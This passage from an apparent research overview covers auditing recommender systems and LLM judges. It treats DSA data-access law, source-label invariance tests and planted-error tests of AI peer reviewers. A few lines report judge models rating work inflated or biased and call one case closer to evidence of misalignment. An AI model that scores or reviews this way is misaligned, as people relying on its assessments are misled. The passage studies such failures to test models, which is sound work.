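| Article 37 | An independent auditor, every year | The company's algorithmic systems, including test environments |
| Article 40(12) | Eligible researchers, with or without a university post | Data already public on the service |
| Article 40(4) | Researchers at research organisations, vetted by a national regulator | Non-public data named in an approved request |

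Researchers may use either part of Article 40 only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

Article 40(12) has applied since 2023 and has led to the main enforcement decision on research access. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA, for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to research (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The obstacles to research accounted for €40 million of the fine (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). X had three employees assessing researchers' applications for data access part-time. It approved none before late January 2024 and had rejected about 95% by May.

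The Commission held that X may not charge eligible researchers for this access, or turn them away because they live outside the EU or have no institutional affiliation. X also may not use its terms to stop them scraping public data. Marsh and Seiling explain that researchers do not need advance permission, but X may block a scraper it does not recognise, and the researcher must then prove eligibility. The order concerns the collection of public data, so an auditor who runs fake accounts cannot count on its protection.

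X's practices do not yet comply with the decision. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced in July that X would provide free access and stop banning scraping by eligible researchers. X has six months, until January 2027, to do so. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit its own changes. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that Musk is also trying to overturn the fine in court, with the US government's support. Other companies have been more open. The research blog snurb.info cites tracking data in which TikTok approved about three quarters of applications, while X rejected about the same share.

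Article 40(4) took full effect in October 2025 and has produced very little so far. On the first day, a Dutch team asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, refused the request in February 2026. The application failed five of seven criteria. The team could not prove that its members were researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. The team accepts much of the blame and advises applicants to prepare a legal case with their university's lawyers and security staff.

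Regulators had not approved a single request by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Applicants must also file a separate request for each platform, which makes it harder to compare how platforms handle the same material.

### Legal compliance and good judgement

Auditors under Article 37 of the DSA get far more access than outside researchers, but the platform pays for the audit, and the auditors assess whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA. Those duties include finding and reducing systemic risks, but there is no general duty to rank good information above bad, so a platform could pass the audit even if its feed ranks information badly.

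*The DSA's Blind Spot* shows a large gap between the letter of a rule and its purpose. The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but it defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote. The study paired three fake teenage accounts with three adult accounts that had the same interests and collected 7,095 TikTok videos over ten days. The formal advertisements shown to the teenage accounts had no detectable link to their interests. Influencers' promotions and brands' own posts did have a link, five to eight times as strong as the one for formal advertisements shown to the adult accounts. The sample of three pairs is small, but a compliance check limited to formal advertisements would have missed the problem.

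The DSA helps outsiders find a standard that the company accepts, which is one of their hardest tasks. Article 27 requires platforms to declare the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Panigutti and colleagues suggest testing whether those declarations match how the systems work. For example, if a platform declares that a signal has no effect and a sock-puppet audit finds a clear effect, the system departs from the platform's own account.

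### What company data add and leave out

Article 40(4) could in principle fill some of the gaps in outside evidence. Researchers could request the candidate posts that a ranker did not select, which they cannot collect through sock-puppet accounts. They have also asked for the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a feature. These tests measure the feature's causal effects on real users, at a scale that outsiders cannot match.

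Researchers first have to know what data to ask for. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns reports that Weller considers these still superficial. The law also never defines "data". According to a summary of Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms narrow the term to anonymised, aggregated and predefined datasets. Aggregates can hide effects that differ between users, as the averages in the AI-agent audit of X probably did.

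The DSA Transparency Database records platforms' decisions to act against content almost in real time (European Commission, 2025). An auditor of moderation filters can use it to study what platforms restrict and why, but not to count the harmful posts that a filter let through. Article 40 is also limited to the designated services, so a company that uses an LLM judge internally has no duty under it to show researchers anything.

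Outside observation is still needed to check what companies supply. French researchers recorded the advertisements that a sample of X users saw in 2023 and 2024 and found only 58% of them in X's official archive. Fabbri reports that the others were probably missing because advertisements from suspended or deleted accounts had disappeared. The archive was also slow by design. A search took three minutes and 20 seconds even when it found nothing, because the page checked for an answer 100 times, two seconds apart.

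### Deceiving platforms and affecting bystanders

Auditors who run fake accounts deceive the platform because a company that knows about a test may behave differently. Housing testers deceived landlords for the same reason. The deception is easier to defend when it places little burden on other people. Wilson and Mislove obtained approval from their university's ethics board, agreed to pay any fees the hiring sites charged, and designed the study to put little load on the sites' servers. They also planned to label every invented job posting and profile as not real, so that nobody would waste time on an application. The label should not favour one group of invented candidates over another as long as every profile carries the same one.

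Some fake accounts affect strangers more than others. Panigutti and colleagues use the term "carrier puppet" for an account whose effects carry over to real users, for example because it places advertisements that they see. Even an account that never posts can have some effect, since a recommender may count its likes and views as signs of popularity. The AI agents on X wrote nothing, but if they liked 6% of posts across all 200,000 recorded exposures, they gave about 12,000 likes. That is trivial for X as a whole, but a few likes could matter for a post with a small audience.

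Yan and Wu fetched TikTok recommendations without registering views, which avoids this problem, but their accounts still had to watch videos during training. An auditor who wants to know how a feed responds to likes has to like posts. Running fewer accounts reduces the disturbance but widens the margins of error.

A volunteer who installs a browser extension can consent to sharing their own behaviour, but the extension also records posts by other people, who have not agreed to this. Auditors can reduce the privacy risk by storing only the fields they need and publishing scores or post identifiers instead of text. This makes the work harder to check, particularly once posts have been deleted. Missing data of this kind limited the repeat audit of TikTok.

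### The case for restrictions

Platforms argue that their data are sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. This worry has a basis, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app built by a university researcher. Researchers reply that the same companies sell data. Marsh and Seiling point out that the access X gave approved researchers matched a package anyone could buy. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to refuse that access. This argument is weaker for private messages or browsing histories, where the strict security tests in Article 40(4) are easier to justify.

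Security and spam are better arguments for banning fake accounts. LinkedIn, Glassdoor and Monster gave evidence in *Sandvig* about fake accounts on their sites, and a detection system has no obvious way to distinguish a researcher's fake account from a fraudster's. A platform could exempt auditors who register their accounts or internet addresses in advance. This would work well for collecting public posts, which look the same to everyone, but in a sock-puppet audit the company would know which accounts belonged to the auditors and could treat them differently.

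## Changing a detail that should not matter

An auditor of a feed or a search engine usually has to work with existing posts and pages. An LLM judge scores any text it receives, so an auditor can submit the same article twice with one detail changed. An invariance test checks whether the score stays the same, as it should if the detail is irrelevant to quality. The detail could be an author's name in AI peer review or a word for a social group in a moderation filter. Many recent tests have changed the stated source of a text.

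### How an invariance test works

The invented news ranker's hidden score was *a* × reliability + *b* × confident tone + chance. Rewriting an article in a more confident tone leaves its reliability unchanged, so that term cancels out:

score of confident version − score of original = *b* × change in tone + chance

If an auditor scores N texts with label A and again with label B, the estimated effect of the label is the mean paired difference:

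mean difference = [(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + … + (A_N − B_N)] ÷ N

Here A₁ is the score of the first text with label A, and B₁ is its score with label B. The standard error is the standard deviation of the N differences divided by √N. *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026) uses this formula to measure how identity swaps change six models' ratings. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because scores usually differ far more between two articles than between two versions of one article.

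A mean difference well away from zero shows that the score depends on something other than quality as the auditor has defined it. It doesn't show which of the two scores is more accurate. A judge that gives every article 50 points would also pass, despite being useless, because its scores never change with the label.

### The same statement from different people

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested the effect of source labels on four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from the French company Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements of its own position on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements.

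All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten source conditions. In one, the prompt named no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to an unspecified language model, one of the four models by name, "a person", or a person from the US, France or China. In total, the models gave 192,000 ratings.

When the prompt named no source, average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, agreement fell for all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.2 percentage points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the average drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini.

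DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The explanation it generated for the 0% rating was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2 similarly lowered its rating of a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare from 95% to 0% when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA", and its explanation referred to a mismatch with the American system.

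Germani and Spitale argue from such cases that the models seem to have checked whether a statement matched the view they associated with the author's country, and were not expressing hostility to a nationality. On Gaza, the Chinese label slightly raised DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement, which fits this account.

These ratings measure agreement, not quality, and a reader can disagree with a well-sourced, carefully argued article. The prompt also didn't specify whose point of view the model should take, so a model might have treated the label as part of the question. The study therefore shows that a label can change a model's verdict on an identical text, but not how much the same label would change a score for accuracy or sourcing.

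The unlabelled ratings were already near the top of the scale, so a label could lower them much more than it could raise them. Germani and Spitale also compared labelled and unlabelled ratings as if they came from separate groups of statements, although every statement appeared in both. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

### Labels and newer judges

Later studies asked newer models about quality, but with different labels and texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He had written all four and never put them online. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

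On average, the name Chen lowered scores by about 0.05 points or less compared with Sergey. The averages hide larger effects on single documents:

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Overview of junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
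| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

*Score with "Chen" minus score with "Sergey".*

Popov reports the average penalties for Claude and Gemini as statistically significant, but his margins of error come from repeated scores of the same four documents. Treating those documents as a sample of documents in general gives a 95% interval for Gemini's average of about −0.44 to +0.34. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that a filename can change a particular document's score, but almost no evidence about which name Gemini would favour across a large pile of submissions.

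A label's effect can also depend on how the auditor delivers it. Popov compared the scores Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exam answer when the filename included "Claude" and when it named no author. The label raised the score by 0.69 points when he sent the text through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It had almost no effect (+0.01) when another Claude model passed the text on, and it lowered the score by 0.28 points when Sonnet opened the document as a file. An audit that uses only one of these routes could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong for people who use another.

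Labels that tell a model whether it is judging its own work have had a more consistent effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients, such as a character or a setting, from a list of 200. The models then rated one another's choices on a 7-point scale. Every ingredient came from the same list, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen it. Choices labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Compared with unlabelled ratings, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them.

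A change in a rating may not change what a model does next. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that 40 versions of language models rated an answer 0.1 points higher on a 7-point scale, on average, when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. But when they gave 34 versions wrong answers to correct, the models corrected all of them under both labels. The wrong answers may have been too easy to spot for the label to make a difference.

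### Every edit also changes the wording

Replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" changes the author's apparent background, but it also changes the wording of the prompt, and language models can react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this undermines many invariance tests. Changing the detail of interest always changes the wording too, so the auditor can't attribute the whole effect to the detail.

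In their main example, Yang and colleagues swapped every gendered word in 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. A small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions, a percentage called the flip rate. They then left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence in each question, which flipped 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

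A larger model from the same family did react slightly more to gender swaps than to paraphrases, with flip rates of 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). An auditor who reported only the 7.4% would still have greatly exaggerated the effect of gender.

The paraphrase used as a control has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. In a separate check on one clinical question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%. A control that changes too little text makes the edit look harmful, and one that changes too much can hide a real effect.

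Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that each edit changed. As a control, they asked GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. For one short message about arm pain, the gender swap changed one token, so the control replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

They then compared the two kinds of edit text by text. Let *d* be the distance between a model's answer probabilities before and after an edit. For each text, they calculated:

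excess change = *d*(original, edit under test) − *d*(original, paraphrase)

A paired t-test shows whether the average excess is above zero. The flip rate is a single number for a whole set of texts, so it needs a different test. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of the texts, with replacement, and counted the samples in which the edit flipped no more answers than the paraphrase.

They applied these tests to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found that a patient's gender and style of writing influenced models' medical advice. The reanalysis covered 100 cases and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three yes-or-no questions, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five involved the smaller model and edits that used "colourful" language, such as exclamations, and none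 involved a change of gender.

Repeating the original prompt would have been a weaker control than paraphrasing it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than repetition did, but only 2 of those 14 changed them more than paraphrasing did.

The reanalysis doesn't show that the models ignored gender. A hundred cases may be too few to detect a small effect, and paraphrases can also slightly alter the meaning of a medical text, which makes an effect harder to distinguish from the baseline. Some of the colourful edits, however, made a message several times longer, which the paraphrases often couldn't match, so part of the one remaining effect may come from the size of the edit.

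### Change in one direction

An edit and its control can cause the same amount of change while only one of them pushes scores in a consistent direction. Suppose a website promotes articles that an LLM judge scores at 60 or above. An auditor submits six articles with the label "Outlet A". The auditor then submits them with the label "Outlet B", and finally with the original label and an equally small change of wording. These scores are invented:

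| Article | Outlet A | Outlet B | Paraphrase | Change from label | Change from paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 68 | 76 | −4 | +4 |
| 2 | 65 | 62 | 62 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 58 | 53 | 62 | −5 | +4 |
| 4 | 81 | 79 | 76 | −2 | −5 |
| 5 | 49 | 45 | 51 | −4 | +2 |
| 6 | 70 | 67 | 67 | −3 | −3 |
| Average size of change | | | | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average change | | | | −3.5 | −0.2 |

The label lowers every score, while the paraphrase raises some and lowers others. If the auditor ignores the direction of these changes, the label and the paraphrase look equally disruptive. The flip rate is even more misleading, because only the paraphrase moves an article, article 3, across the threshold of 60.

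To estimate the effect of the label, the auditor takes the change in each article's score caused by the label and subtracts the change caused by the paraphrase. The mean difference is −3.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −8.5 to 1.9, so six articles aren't enough to show that the label has an effect. With 60 articles and the same mean and spread, the interval would run from about −4.6 to −2.0, and the auditor could conclude that the judge gives articles lower scores when they are labeled as coming from Outlet B.

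Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, then changed the labels on the answer options. It got 39 right both times, but 11 answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt exactly changed four answers, so the new labels seem to have affected some answers without making them better or worse overall.

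Yang and colleagues found a consistent shift that flipped very few answers. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which profession each person had. Swapping the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. To measure direction, they fitted a simple regression:

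change in log-odds of "professor" = β × direction of swap + error

The direction is +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man. The change is measured against the paraphrased version. The estimate of β was −0.49, so turning a man into a woman cut the odds of "professor" by almost 40%. A probability of 50%, for example, would fall to 38%. Few answers flipped, because the model's probabilities for most biographies were close to 0% or 100%.

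Such a small shift may hardly affect a filter with a fixed threshold, but it could matter in a ranking, where small differences in score can decide the order. It is also harder to detect from outside. Yang and colleagues read the model's answer probabilities directly, but many companies don't provide them. An auditor with only black-box access can instead ask for numerical scores, as in the example above, or ask the same question many times and estimate the probabilities from the answers.

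### When the source is part of the evidence

An invariance test assumes that the detail is irrelevant, and whether a source label is irrelevant depends on the standard. Let Q be quality by the stated standard, T the text and S the source. The source is irrelevant if:

E[Q | T, S] = E[Q | T]

Once a judge has the text, learning the source should not change its best estimate of quality. This holds for Popov's test, because the quality of a document's writing depends only on its words. It also seems to hold for the statement about Taiwan, because an author's nationality has no bearing on whether Taiwan ought to be independent.

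The outlet should affect the judgement if the standard is the probability that a report is true. Readers often can't check a report from a distant war, so they have good reason to trust it less if it comes from an outlet that has invented stories before. By this standard, a judge that ignored the outlet would pass the invariance test but make worse judgements.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found some source preferences that look sensible. They gave twelve models pairs of texts with the same content but different sources. The models chose the text attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable in general.

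Some of their other results are hard to defend by any standard. Models often treated an outlet differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year, although the two are equivalent. Auditors can use this kind of test even when the source is legitimate evidence, because it changes only how the prompt describes the source.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, avoided much of the ambiguity by stating a standard. They had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and research papers that met a list of requirements. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, checked which requirements each result met. The researchers then swapped the displayed sources within pairs of results that met the same requirements. The models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it carried the name of a shop they preferred.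 The effect was smaller for hotels and papers, at 2 to 24 points.

In the original searches, a preferred source could outweigh a requirement. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred source and the better one from a source the model tended to avoid, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time in the typical case. When the better result came from the preferred source instead, that fell to 2%. The paired results may also have differed in ways the requirements didn't cover, so the swaps are better evidence that the source itself mattered.

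The models may have used the source to guess missing facts. When a listing gave no price, some models justified their choice by saying the shop was usually cheap. Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products and repeated the test on five models. The preferred shop's share of choices fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across the five models but still ranged from 59% to 94%. Guesses about price therefore explain only part of the preference. The rest could come from guesses about other things, such as delivery, or from the name alone. An auditor can narrow this down by including every fact the standard requires in both versions.

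A label that is good evidence in one setting can also be useless in another. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products in which an invented shop had the better product 80% of the time, so the shop's name predicted quality. The models continued to rely on the name when it no longer did, choosing that shop in 70% to 75% of new pairs in which both products were equally good.

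When a source is relevant, the auditor has to work out how much it should count. Suppose two outlets publish reports that look equally well sourced, but 90% of the first outlet's reports turn out to be true and 80% of the second's. Swapping the outlets' names on a report should then change a judge's estimate of the probability that it is true by about ten percentage points. A change of 30 points would be excessive, and no change would mean that the judge was ignoring useful evidence. The auditor therefore needs a sound record of each outlet's reliability, and published ratings are only a partial substitute. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which compares models' trust in eight news outlets with the ratings of the website Media Bias/Fact Check, treats a match as agreement with one contested professional standard, not as proof that the models are right.

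## Planting flaws that a good rater should catch

A judge that gives every article 50 points passes any invariance test. An auditor can catch it with the reverse test, by making an article worse in a known way and checking whether the score falls or the judge names the flaw. Because the auditor planted the flaw, nobody else has to supply the right answer. Researchers also plant flaws in models to test auditors, but here the flaw is in the material that the model rates.

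In the invented news ranker, the auditor could change a figure in an article's opening so that it contradicts a table further down. The tone stays the same, so that term cancels out:

score of flawed version − score of original = *a* × change in reliability + chance

A planted flaw tests *a*, the weight a ranker gives to reliability, while an invariance test estimates *b*, the weight it gives to tone. A ranker can pass either test and fail the other.

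Most recent tests of this kind concern AI peer review, in which a language model reads a scientific paper and writes a referee's report. Papers suit the method because they contain many numbers, equations and claims that must agree with one another. The auditor edits sound papers, checks that each edit introduces a real error a careful reader could notice, and submits the altered copies for review. Another language model usually decides whether each review identified the planted error, and people check a sample of its decisions.

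### Detection and false alarms

A judge that calls every article flawed catches every planted flaw, so an auditor needs two rates:

detection rate = flawed items flagged ÷ all flawed items

false-alarm rate = sound items flagged ÷ all sound items

If the two rates are equal, the judge can't tell flawed items from sound ones. Suppose a news app receives 1,000 articles, 50 of which have a serious flaw, and can choose between two judges:

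| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 2% |
| Flawed articles flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Sound articles flagged | 190 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 19% | 61% |

Judge A looks better on detection alone, but four out of five of its flags are wrong. Precision, shown in the last row, depends partly on how common flaws are. Judge A's precision would be 82% in a test where half the articles were flawed, so an auditor who plants many flaws can make a judge look more trustworthy than it would be in use.

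Running a reviewer several times catches more flaws but adds false alarms. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run, with a 10% chance that one of them is a real critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to check about 100 items to find one such error.

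### Two older models that missed most errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference. The models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Mistral's Pixtral-Large, finished training before the papers were submitted, so they could not have seen the papers or the human reviews.

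Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some made the abstract inconsistent with the results, such as a 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract where the results still had 2.25. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in place and checked that each error was detectable.

With an ordinary prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to verify claims against the results, tables and figures raised this to 22.2%, so the models could detect some of the errors they had missed, but only when told to check. Alharbi doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so the instruction may also have produced more unfounded criticism.

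Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims and 36% of contradictory numbers, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy fell as a model got deeper, when the tables showed that it rose.

The models' scores hardly separated good papers from bad. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Both models' averages for these groups were between 7.0 and 7.2 when given only the text, and between 7.1 and 8.1 when also given the figures. Alharbi chose the groups partly by their human scores, which guarantees a wide range in those scores, but models that judged quality much as the reviewers did should still have shown some of the same spread.

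Giving Qwen the papers' figures raised its scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points in every group, including the rejected papers, and made it detect fewer errors. This combination is closer to evidence of misalignment than a missed error alone, which may only show a lack of ability. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had not received.

Alharbi also varied the authors' stated affiliations. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no affiliation, 7.44 with prestigious ones and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large's scores varied just as little. Affiliation had no significant effect on error detection either. This is good evidence against a large prestige effect in these two models, but a rater that barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones may also be insensitive to other differences. The obscure institutions were invented, so the test provides little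 evidence about how the models treat real universities of low standing.

### Two benchmarks of stronger systems

Two other studies from 2026 tested stronger systems and found far higher detection rates. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They made three flawed copies of each paper and kept a clean one. A flawed copy normally had four errors: a misreported citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a more general problem, such as a contradiction between methods and results. The errors ranged from subtle ones to blatant ones, such as an abstract that referred to 140 dwarf galaxies when the study covered 14.

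They compared twelve reviewer systems, including their own, Skepthical, which checks equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers and retrieves cited papers. Three general-purpose models each received either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions taken from Skepthical. A further experiment used a 471-word prompt that named the four kinds of error to look for. The table gives the share of planted errors detected and the share of flags on the clean copies that the adjudicators judged clearly false.

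| System | Astrophysics: detected | Astrophysics: false flags | Machine learning: detected | Machine learning: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 1.0% | 43.9% | 5.9% |
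| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 37.3% | 5.6% | 51.1% | 22.7% |

Skepthical had the highest detection rate on astrophysics, and GPT-5.5 with full instructions had the highest on machine learning, though its lead over Skepthical there was not statistically significant. Skepthical's lead over GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt was not significant on either subject. An auditor who looked only at detection would therefore rate these two about equally, although false flags were five to six times as common for GPT-5.5.

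The false-flag percentages are shares of flags, not of papers, so they are not false-alarm rates as defined above. Skepthical raised 205 flags on the 30 clean papers, and seven (3%) were judged false. If each of the seven was in a different paper, 23% of the clean papers received a false flag. The percentage can also rise while reviews improve. On machine learning, the full instructions cut GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

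Most of the strong systems found numerical errors the easiest to catch. On astrophysics, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7 with the full instructions, wrote short programs to check calculations and caught 91% of the numerical errors. Citation errors were the hardest to catch. Skepthical caught 47% of them on astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. On machine learning, several systems that retrieved nothing did about as well as Skepthical on citation errors, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. Mathematical criticism was the least reliable. Across the leading systems, adjudicators rejected 30% of the mathematics flags on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning.

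The detection figures are better supported than the false-flag figures. One of the researchers checked 132 detection decisions for a single paper, without seeing the verdicts of the three models that had made them, and agreed with 127. Nobody made a similar check of the false flags, on which the adjudicating models often disagreed. Skepthical's mathematics module also adjudicated every system's mathematics flags, so if it made a mistake in reviewing a paper and repeated it in adjudicating, the mistake would not have counted against Skepthical.

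Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning caught the most, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Readers need that statement to judge whether the researchers picked out favourable results.

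Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the ranking partly reflects how many comments each system made. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, about seven comments per error, while Reviewer3 made 125 comments, about four per error. The papers may also have contained errors before any were planted, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

Neither benchmark tested human reviewers on the same errors, so a detection rate of 70% can't show whether these systems are better or worse than people at finding them. The models are also a generation older than those in Popov's filename test.

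### Whether the score falls

A ranker or a filter may give only a score, and a reviewer that names an error may still recommend the paper. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, therefore measured changes in the whole review. They took 133 published AI papers and broke the link between results and claims, for example by lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807 while the conclusion stayed the same. They also made harmless edits to spelling, grammar and layout, which play the same role as the paraphrase baseline in an invariance test. The effect of a flaw is then:

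effect = average change after harmful edits − average change after harmless edits

Dycke and Gurevych found no statistically significant effect of the planted flaws on any automatic reviewer's overall score, share of positive remarks or number of comments about soundness. The reviewers used models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. To check that the test could detect a response, Dycke and Gurevych added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score. The test detected this reviewer's response on all three measures.

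Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that fails this test will also fail on real papers, though passing doesn't guarantee good performance. The first claim holds only if the planted flaws are at least as serious and noticeable as natural ones. A good reviewer might keep the same score after one number in a table changed, especially if the paper had other strengths.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested pass-or-fail verdicts, where that excuse is weaker. They used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. For each of 493 conversations, the small model Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is also small and old. It should have passed the first answer and failed the second, but did so in only 186 pairs, or 37.7%:

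| | Bad answer failed | Bad answer passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer passed | 186 | 107 | 293 |
| Good answer failed | 112 | 88 | 200 |
| Total | 298 | 195 | 493 |

These counts give a detection rate of 298 ÷ 493, or 60%, and a false-alarm rate of 200 ÷ 493, or 41%. Random guessing would score 50% on both and get 25% of the pairs right. The judge did better than that, but not by enough to be useful. Some of the failures may have occurred because Mistral-7B didn't produce the answer it was asked for, although the researchers inspected the pairs.

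Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. Most of the unchanged verdicts were fails under both criteria, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. The first experiment is therefore stronger evidence of bad judgement, though only about one small model.

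### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted errors may be unusually easy for a language model to find, because another language model often wrote them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about its own test, in which the best system caught 71.6% of errors planted in papers from eight fields. The auditor also chooses how hard the errors are to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, so he made harder ones, often by deleting text. A detection rate of 71% therefore partly reflects how hard he chose to make the test, and only comparisons between systems on the same errors avoid this problem.

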